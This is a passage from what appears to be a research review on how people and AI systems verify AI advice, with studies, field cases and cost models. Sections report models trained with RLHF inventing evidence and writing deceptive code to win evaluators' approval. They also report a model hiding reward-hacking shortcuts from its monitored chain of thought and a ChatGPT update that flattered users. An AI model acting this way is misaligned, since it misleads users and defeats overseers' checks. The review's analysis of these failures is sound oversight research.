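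In the terms used earlier, the person's own answer acts as a verifier. It accepts a share a of right advice and a share 1 − a of wrong advice, so its J is 2a − 1, or 0.42 in this case. People can improve on this by using their confidence, counting a disagreement heavily against the advisor when they feel certain of their answer and almost ignoring it when they were guessing.

This account largely reconciles the two sets of results. To rule out learning from agreement, Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant felt sure of all four answers but got two wrong, and they made every assistant agree with the participant exactly twice. With a at 50%, J is 0, and the agreement rate is 50% however good the advisor is. Confidence could not help either, because people were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

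Other differences may have contributed. Participants heard from each advisor 100 times in Pescetelli and Yeung's study, but only four times before the final question in Jones and colleagues' study. Jones and colleagues add that a choice between two options reveals less about an advisor than a numerical estimate does, and that a fluent argument can make a poor answer sound plausible.

The two results suggest that, without feedback, people can judge an advisor about as well as they can do the task themselves. A clinician who is right about 90% of common complaints can use her own judgment as a verifier with a J of 0.8. For rare diseases that she gets right 55% of the time, J drops to 0.1. The calculation for rare diseases assumes only two possible diagnoses, but the general point holds for more.

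Judging by agreement also goes wrong when the person and the advisor share mistakes. If a person is right 71% of the time, an advisor who always gives the same answer appears perfect, while an independent advisor who is right 80% of the time appears right only 63% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung report such distortions in further experiments, in which they made the advisors' judgments depend on the participants'. An AI trained on a hospital's past diagnoses could gain the trust of the doctors there by repeating their habitual errors.

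### Feedback and explanations in 74 earlier studies

If feedback matters this much, its absence from experiments may have distorted the research on human-AI teams. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only 10 gave participants outcome feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. A typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, without practice or being told the right answers.

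The researchers used the same measure (g) as Vaccaro and colleagues, which is positive when a team beats both of its members.

| Condition | Number of results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

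Overall, the estimated advantage of feedback was 0.34 standard deviations (interval −0.01 to 0.69), and the evidence for it was weak. The evidence was stronger for teams whose AI explained its answers, with an estimated advantage of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). For teams without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

This pattern makes sense if an explanation is a claim that people need to test. A person who learns that an answer was wrong can reread its explanation and learn to recognize bad ones. A person who never learns the right answer can't do this, so the explanation only makes the AI more convincing.

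The evidence is correlational, however. None of the 74 studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger, Burton and colleagues checked 12 other characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But the 24 results with both feedback and explanations come from four studies, on predicting rearrest, classifying reviews, answering law-school test questions and labelling images. Something unusual about one or two of these studies could account for much of the effect.

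Unlike these studies, Jones and colleagues used random assignment, and their experiments support the claim that feedback teaches people whom to trust. But they measured whether people followed the assistant, not whether the team outperformed its best member, so they leave open whether learning whom to trust is enough to achieve that.

### How well people check AI work

When no outside source supplies the right answer, someone has to determine whether the AI's answer is correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on plausible but false AI answers, divides this task into four steps. A person must suspect that an answer needs checking, check it, find the error, and act on the result. A failure at any step leads the person to accept a false answer. Nearly all the studies in the review measured whether people relied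 on the answer, which alone does not show which step failed, and only 8 of the 18 also examined suspicion or checking.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) removed the first two obstacles by telling people to check and giving them time to do it. They paid 106 freelancers in the UK to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without AI chatbots. Half also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

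GPT-4 was right about 75% of the questions. After their research, the participants were right about 74% without the list and 73% with it. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without research.

The research made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Several said they had concluded that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

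A search that finds no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that searching reveals a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and appears to reveal one for 10% of right answers. A search that finds nothing should then multiply the odds that the AI is right by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a search that finds a contradiction should multiply them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If a careful researcher did this for many wrong answers, her odds that the AI was right would fall by a geometric average of about 27%. The participants' average rose, so they must have missed contradictions, given them too little weight, or given too much weight to searches that found nothing. However, only 12 of the AI's answers were wrong, so a few questions with misleading sources could have had a large influence.

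The list of questions to research was of limited use. Subject experts judged that only 39% of the questions would help a layperson find the right answer.

Showing people AI-written arguments for both possible answers helped slightly more. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with an AI that was right 75% of the time when it answered alone. People who simply talked to it were right 69% of the time. Those who read the arguments first were right 73% of the time, which was still no more accurate than the AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that reading both arguments improved people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong.

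These results are at odds with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the study's transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which takes no skill at finding the model's errors. The message counts only weakly support this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If they are right, the team's advantage will disappear once the model can answer every question its users can.

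### Checking an agent that works on its own

A person verifying the work of an AI agent that browses the web or writes files has more to check than a single answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots, in three studies of 12 people each. In the first study, people ran the agent and could step in at any time. With the agent, they put the right pizza in an online basket in eight of nine attempts, but correctly calculated a family's savings from annual aquarium passes in only two of 12.

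The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps. When they accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. An agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is good, and a summary of the plan doesn't show the mistake.

For the final study they built a new display that listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four results with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the results in each set were wrong. The average scores in the paper are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts:

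| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections. People accepted 46% of wrong results with either display, but they were more confident when they did so with the new one. Because the study had so few people, the interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The effect on confidence in wrong results is also uncertain, as its interval only just excludes zero.

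One possible explanation for the higher confidence is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met. If that assessment was wrong, the tick repeated the error but looked like the result of a check. Recchia and colleagues' list of research questions had a similar weakness, because the model that had given the wrong answer also wrote the list. A checking aid can't be relied on to expose an error that influenced how the aid was made.

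The review by Blanchard and colleagues suggests that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, because it makes answers easier to check. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In one study in the review, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice. In another, descriptions of where a particular AI system tended to fail helped people find errors in three tasks.

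### When a model learns from human approval

A person's mistakes as a verifier matter more if a developer trains a model on that person's judgments. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the original model to earn high scores from the reward model. If people habitually accept certain kinds of wrong answers, the model can learn to exploit this by producing them.

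In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the story model with either of two predictors of human ratings, one learned from ratings of answers to similar questions and the other from users' general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

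The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers about the stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge programs, with 10 minutes for each. Training raised the share of outputs that these evaluators approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share that were right. To measure false acceptances, Wen and colleagues used questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

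- With the predictor for similar questions, false acceptances rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.
- With the general predictor, they rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.
- For programs, they rose by 18.3 points.

The evaluators reported that the trained story model invented evidence or quoted it selectively. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. This looks like the same exploitable error as in the training experiments, with a person as the verifier.

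Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The models that predicted the ratings were not given the story. The story model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its verifier could not have recognized a correct answer, so training could reward only plausible argument. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

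Chandna and colleagues also repeated the training with the general predictor. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that it was exploiting the predictor. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This is good evidence that the language model needed a better-informed verifier to learn the task.

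The shortened stories do not fully explain the original result. The older model gained reward while losing accuracy when trained on them, but the newer model did not, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have played a part. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues' measurements of what people accepted therefore still stand, but they describe models trained under conditions that a careful developer would try to avoid.

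## Evidence from deployed systems

Verifiers also fail in ordinary use, where nobody plants the errors. Companies, clinics and mathematicians have published accounts of such failures, some involving patients or a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. These accounts usually lack a known right answer for every case and a preset error rate. They are also selective, because an organisation can report only the errors it noticed and may not report all of those. A few published cases can show that a kind of error occurs and how people found it, but not how common the error is.

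### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. It may reveal, for instance, that a model plans to copy a test's expected output into its program instead of solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for such shortcuts during one training run.

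Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the drop and concluded that the penalty was working. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that features of the answers associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

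If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the discussed ones fell by about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect a change in how the model wrote about shortcuts, with little change in how often it disclosed them.

The penalty had an exploitable error like those in the laboratory studies, because a shortcut was more likely to escape punishment if the reasoning did not mention it. Google also had a similar run for comparison, which field records rarely include. Google hid the reasoning from the training signal in that run, and mentions of shortcuts then stayed roughly constant. The faulty run was small, and no production model came from it.

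A related fault at Anthropic did affect production models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught it. At a rate of 8%, such an audit would miss the fault about once in 4,000 attempts, provided the auditor knew what to look for. A separate fault in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

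Exposure alone does not show that training changed the models' reasoning. One contributor to Redwood's post thinks that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but guesses that these accidents were not the main cause.

### User ratings and an overly agreeable chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

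OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the effect of this preference. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

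Three kinds of check preceded the release:

- Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured excessive agreeableness.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as excessive agreeableness.

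OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check for flattery because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. If users approve of flattery, their ratings will reinforce it in training and count in its favour in the trial, so the trial ratings add little evidence beyond the training ratings.

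On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some may not have used the updated model. For those who did, an error in the verifier had become an error in their advisor. OpenAI has since said that it will test for excessive agreeableness before releases and let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user data look good.

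### False lemmas in AI-assisted mathematics

A verifier's errors can spread without any training if later work builds on what it accepts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes this problem in systems that write proofs in ordinary language, which a computer cannot check mechanically as it can a formal proof. The notes record a practitioner's experience, not a controlled study. Liu helped build the systems and describes the notes as biased.

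In one of the systems, Danus, a main agent gives small problems to several worker agents. When a worker proves a lemma (an intermediate result), a separate verifier judges the proof. Accepted lemmas go into a shared graph that records their dependencies. Other workers can then use a lemma without rereading its proof, so a false lemma can become the basis for many more. Liu reports that the verifier occasionally accepts wrong proofs, and warns that with many workers a weak verifier lets false lemmas accumulate until they ruin the run.

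One run lasted about five days and produced 3,157 accepted lemmas, in chains up to 54 long. The final theorem depended on 499 of them. Liu gives no error rate for these lemmas, but even a small one could matter. If each accepted lemma had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a chain of 54 would have a 58% chance of being sound, and all 499 would have less than a 1% chance. For a 95% chance that all 499 were sound, no more than about one accepted lemma in 10,000 could be wrong. A theorem can still be true when its proof is wrong, and mathematicians can often repair the proof.

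A later system, Pharos, gives its workers larger problems. In one run it accepted 273 lemmas, but the final proof used only four. Using so few lemmas leaves fewer places for an error to enter, but each lemma's longer proof may be harder to check.

A checking rule can also introduce an error. Another of the systems, Rethlas, must quote in full any published result it cites. One of its proofs needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. To avoid reproducing the text, Rethlas cited a survey instead, but the survey's version of the theorem left out the part the proof needed.

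Repeated checks can miss errors. Twelve rounds of review by leading AI models found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-open problem in number theory. OSVerify, a checking system from Liu and colleagues, then found an error that affected three places. The system uses one agent to propose possible errors and another to judge whether they are real. It also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal review had missed in all eleven of a set of AI-written OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held.

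These are selected successes, and OSVerify has limits. On a set of research-level problems, with a deliberately weak underlying model, it caught only 58% of wrong solutions while rejecting at most 5% of right ones. Majority voting among 16 verdicts caught 36%.

### AI as advisor and verifier in Kenyan clinics

Field evidence on errors by AI advisors in medicine is limited. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* notes that safety evidence from primary care in poorer settings is still scarce. The most detailed records come from Penda Health, whose AI Consult tool has served as both advisor and verifier.

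In the first version, the AI was an advisor that clinicians consulted by pressing a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how they could request possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from this version. The team rated 85 responses as good or outstanding and 14 as neutral, found none harmful, and could not assess the remaining case. With no harmful responses among 99, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

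The second version is an automatic verifier. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in the background and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

The last two columns below, calculated from the published figures, are approximate.

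| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

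The alerts placed a considerable burden on clinicians. The share of visits in the AI group that triggered a mandatory red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians learned to avoid the errors, though clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Penda was also still adjusting the tool during the first month, which may explain part of the fall.

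Before the study, Penda had relaxed the alerts for missing details in patient histories, because fully acting on them would have changed clinicians' routines too much. It had also fixed a fault that made acknowledging one alert trigger another. Still, in the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those who never saw the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. It then coached clinicians and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The clinicians began to correct many more of the problems, and the tool's effect on errors grew.

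In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

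The two studies are compatible. Many patients in primary care recover despite an imperfect diagnosis, and the trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest benefit. The trial also added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas coaching had increased the effect in the earlier study. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis.

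A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the AI's advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and as mostly or definitely safe in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At most 42 of the 716 involved unsafe or inappropriate advice and at most 195 were cases of full compliance, so clinicians ignored some or all of an acceptable alert without good reason in at least 479 cases. As in the controlled studies of clinicians, they rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

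These figures do not give the AI's false acceptance or false rejection rate, because the panel reviewed only red alerts. Neither study found that the AI's advice had harmed a patient, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### How long the errors lasted and how far they spread

| Case | How long the error went unnoticed | How far it spread | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's penalty | During a training run | One small run, no production model | Google hid the reasoning from the training signal |
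| Anthropic's exposed reasoning | Across the training of several models | About 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, plus two earlier models | Anthropic disclosed the fault |
| GPT-4o's agreeableness | Through testing and about three days of use | Potentially a large share of 500 million weekly users | OpenAI changed the instructions, then restored the old model |
| Error in the Manin proof | Through 12 AI reviews | Three places in one draft | OSVerify suggested repairs |
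| Unsafe advice in Penda's alerts | Varied, since the clinician could spot it at once or follow it | One patient per alert | The clinician could reject it |

How hard an error was to correct depended partly on whether anyone could trace what it had affected. Danus records how its lemmas depend on one another, so it can withdraw a false lemma along with everything built on it. Training a model leaves no such record of which reward produced which behaviour. OpenAI could quickly reverse its GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version, but doing so also removed the update's other changes.

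The clinical errors may be less contained than they look. Each alert concerned one patient, and a clinician saw it before acting, but the same model served every clinic, so a systematic error could recur wherever the same kind of case appeared. The 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts are known only because the trial employed physicians to review them. In ordinary practice, a clinician who followed such an alert might never learn that it was wrong.

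## Costs and returns of improving each role

An organisation with a limited budget can spend it on better advice, better checking, or better use of the advisor and verifier it already has. The best option is the one that prevents the most harm for its price.

By the gate formula, a wrong proposal gets through only if the advisor makes the mistake and the verifier then accepts it:

share of decisions that are wrong approvals = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals accepted

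Lowering one error rate by a percentage point therefore prevents more wrong approvals when the other rate is high. If 30% of an AI's suggestions are wrong and a physician accepts 30% of the wrong ones, lowering either rate by a point prevents three wrong approvals per 1,000 files. If 70% of the suggestions are wrong and the physician still accepts 30% of the wrong ones, lowering the physician's rate by a point prevents seven, while lowering the AI's prevents three.

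### How prices and stakes change the best purchase

Suppose the clinic's AI is right 70% of the time and the senior physician accepts 90% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones. Each file she rejects needs a second look, which costs $20 and always finds the right diagnosis. The clinic can make one of three changes, at invented prices:

- **Better AI.** For a single payment of $30,000, the AI is right ten percentage points more often.
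- **More careful checking.** For an extra $2 per file, the physician accepts only 20% of wrong suggestions.
- **Selective checking.** The physician skips the half of the files on which the AI is most confident, which saves $10 of her time per skipped file. The AI is right on 90% of those files and 50% of the others.

The table shows the net benefit of each change:

| Situation | Better AI | More careful checking | Selective checking |
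|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 files, $200 of harm per wrong approval | −$15,600 | $6,800 | −$800 |
| 20,000 files, $200 of harm | $114,000 | $68,000 | −$8,000 |
| 20,000 files, $50 of harm | $24,000 | −$22,000 | $97,000 |
| 20,000 harder files (AI right on 30%), $200 of harm | $114,000 | $212,000 | −$520,000 |

In the last row, the AI is right on 50% of the files where it is most confident and 10% of the others.

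The better AI has a fixed price, so it becomes a better investment than more careful checking only above about 7,900 files. When errors do little harm, the physician's time costs more than the errors she would catch, so skipping files gives the best return. On harder files, she has more wrong suggestions to catch, so careful checking gives the best return.

If the clinic both adopts the better AI and checks files more carefully, the combined benefit is smaller than the sum of the separate benefits. At $200 of harm per wrong approval, more careful checking is worth $3,400 per 1,000 files with the original AI but only $1,600 with the better one, because the better AI leaves fewer errors to catch.

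### Workers who decide how much to check

The clinic's calculation assumes that the physician checks as carefully as her employer wants. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who makes that choice herself. She either does a task or delegates it to an AI, and if she delegates, she decides how much effort to put into checking. When she finds an error, she redoes the task. If the AI succeeds with probability p_a, the worker succeeds with probability p_w, and she catches a share φ of the AI's errors, a delegated task succeeds with probability

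p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

Extra effort always catches more errors, but each unit catches fewer than the last. The formula assumes that the worker never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so it leaves out false rejections. This makes checking look better than it often is, because people in the AI advice experiments rejected a good deal of correct advice.

The worker and her employer value the outcome differently. In the main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the worker's effort. The worker succeeds 75% of the time, the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and running the AI is free. Two thresholds determine what the worker does:

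- Delegating without checking beats doing the task if it saves her more than 14 × (0.75 − 0.65) = 1.4 units of effort.
- Checking beats not checking if the first bit of effort catches enough errors to repay its cost, so she needs some skill at finding errors.

Suppose the task takes 2 units of effort and the worker is poor at finding errors. She gains 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 units by delegating without checking, while her employer loses 26 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 2 = 2 units. With these values, the employer breaks even only if she catches about a third of the AI's errors.

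A better advisor can make the employer worse off. If the task takes 1 unit of effort, a worker who cannot find errors does it herself when the AI is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the first threshold falls to 0.7 units, so she delegates and the employer loses 1 unit. She switches abruptly because the benefit of delegating rises in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grew faster than the share delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work, but excessive delegation still occurred.

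The employer can train workers to check better or to work faster. In the examples, better checking was often the cheaper way to reach a required standard, and it helped most when workers began with little skill. This result depends on assumed training costs. If the employer can observe the effort workers put into checking, it can also reward that effort directly, which reduces the number of cases in which the AI makes results worse.

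Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 cases. The clinician did so in 15 cases with the AI, and the AI did so in 14 by itself. The AI cut the average time per case from 173 to 117 seconds. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but that figure depends on the one-case difference between the clinician with the AI and the AI alone. The exercise shows that an employer could fit the model to its own data, but it does not test whether people behave as the model assumes.

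### Checking when new discoveries become scarce

Some AI systems add whatever the verifier accepts to a growing collection and train on it. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, show that such a system needs an ever stricter verifier, because easy discoveries run out while wrong proposals keep coming. If each round yields few repeats of the same discovery, then approximately

wrong items added per new discovery = (δ × U) / (r × M)

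Here U is the share of proposals that are wrong, and δ is the share of those that the verifier accepts. M is the share of proposals that are both right and new, and r is the share of those that the verifier accepts. Right answers already in the collection do not count.

Suppose 30% of proposals are wrong, the verifier accepts 90% of proposals that are both new and right, and the developer wants at most 10% of additions to be wrong. When 20% of proposals are new and right, the verifier can accept up to 6.7% of the wrong ones. When only 0.2% are new and right, the limit falls to 0.067%. A verifier that was good enough at the start can therefore fill the collection with errors later, even if its error rate stays the same.

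To decide how much to spend, Avestimehr and colleagues assume that false acceptances fall as a power of the computing used per check, w:

δ(w) = δ₀ × (w / w₀)^(−a)

They then minimise the cost per proposal divided by the rate of new discoveries minus the rate of wrong additions. When checking costs much less than generating a proposal, the best level of spending is approximately

w = (a × δ₀ × U × w₀^a × c / (r × M))^(1/(a + 1))

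where c is the cost of generating one proposal. If doubling the computing halves false acceptances (a = 1) and new discoveries become 100 times as rare, spending per check should rise tenfold.

That increase cuts false acceptances to a tenth, whereas the limit in the earlier example fell to a hundredth. A developer who followed the spending rule would therefore see the number of wrong items per discovery rise about tenfold. Keeping that ratio steady would require a 100-fold rise in spending. The gap arises because, under the rule, a wrong item cancels only one discovery. This is too lenient if later work builds on the wrong item, as in the shared collections of lemmas in AI-assisted mathematics. Avestimehr and colleagues call the rule stylized and do not offer it as a universal optimum.

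### When to pay for an expensive final check

Many systems have a cheap but unreliable score and an expensive, reliable check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out which answers deserve the expensive check when the goal is to find one answer that passes. The best policy checks an answer only if its chance of passing is above a break-even value τ, which solves

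cost of a check × average of max(chance of passing − τ, 0) = τ × cost of generating and scoring an answer

The expected total cost is the cost of a check divided by τ.

For example, suppose generating and scoring an answer costs $1 and the final check costs $10. One answer in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, while the rest have a 2% chance. The break-even value is 25%, so the system should check only high-scoring answers, at an expected total cost of $40. Checking every answer would cost about $162. If the final check cost 10 cents, the break-even value would fall to 0.6%, so the system should check every answer.

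In practice, these probabilities are not known in advance. The proposed method, ADAP, first generates a few answers and checks the highest-scoring ones, then increases both numbers until an answer passes. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy given the probabilities. That guarantee is loose, but ADAP did much better in tests where a final check cost ten times as much as generating an answer. A fixed plan that solved every problem cost 2.5 times as much as ADAP on 27 mathematics problems and 5.1 times as much on 83 programming problems. At ADAP's average cost, the best fixed plans succeeded in only 74% of trials on the mathematics problems and 88% on the programming problems. The tests excluded problems for which the model had produced no right answer. Without a spending limit, ADAP would never stop on such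 a problem.

When AI agents work in several steps, teams must also decide which steps to check. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (*Sherlock*, 2025) introduced faults into over 100 agent workflows by changing instructions, removing context or replacing outputs. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often corrected mistakes made in the middle, though steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable. A limited budget should therefore go first to the last step, then to the first, and then to the steps with the most inputs. This order helped the Sherlock system spend 26% less on checking than a method that searched for good places to check.

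### Measured returns on better verifiers

Gupta and Joshi collect results from several attempts to improve the verifiers used in training. The first three rows below show gains in the trained model's accuracy, and the others show whether training broke down.

| Improvement | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV, a small model that rechecks only rejected answers | 6% more time per training step | 2.6 to 2.8 points |
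| A rule-based checker followed by a model | 25.7% more training time | 2.3 points |
| xVerify, a model far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify | Computing for the model | 0.8 points |
| Trusted marks every 10 training steps | A tenth of all steps | Models that had levelled off now reached the usual level, but late |
| Trusted marks every 2 training steps | Half of all steps | No collapse |
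| Right answers bought for a targeted 20% of problems | A fifth of the answer key | No collapse |
| Right answers bought for a random 20% of problems | A fifth of the answer key | Collapse |

TinyV adds little time because it rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, where most of the errors are. Rule-based mathematics checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but typically reject 7% to 14% of right ones, so rechecking acceptances would find few errors. Rechecking rejections can create new false acceptances, however, and the TinyV study does not report how often this happened. TinyV gained about five times as much accuracy per extra unit of time as the checker in the second row, but this comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests.

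xVerify may have added so little because many of the errors it removes are ones that only slow learning.

In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the models kept producing the phrase that had fooled the ordinary verifier, even with trusted marks every second step. A developer who can get trusted marks for half of all steps may do better to use some of them to find and fix the verifier's flaw. Such repairs can be cheap. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total.

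Labels on targeted problems helped models that otherwise learned from their own majority vote. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen problems did not prevent collapse, so the choice of problems mattered as much as the number of labels.

Some repairs probably bring little benefit. Zhang found that 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which weak tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false acceptances. But in the same study, far more thorough tests barely raised accuracy on new tasks.

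### Measured returns on better advice

An organisation can also make advice more valuable by asking for it less often. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) built a learner that pays for each piece of advice. Before asking, the learner predicts what the advisor might answer, how it would act on that answer, and how much more reward it would earn. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds the price.

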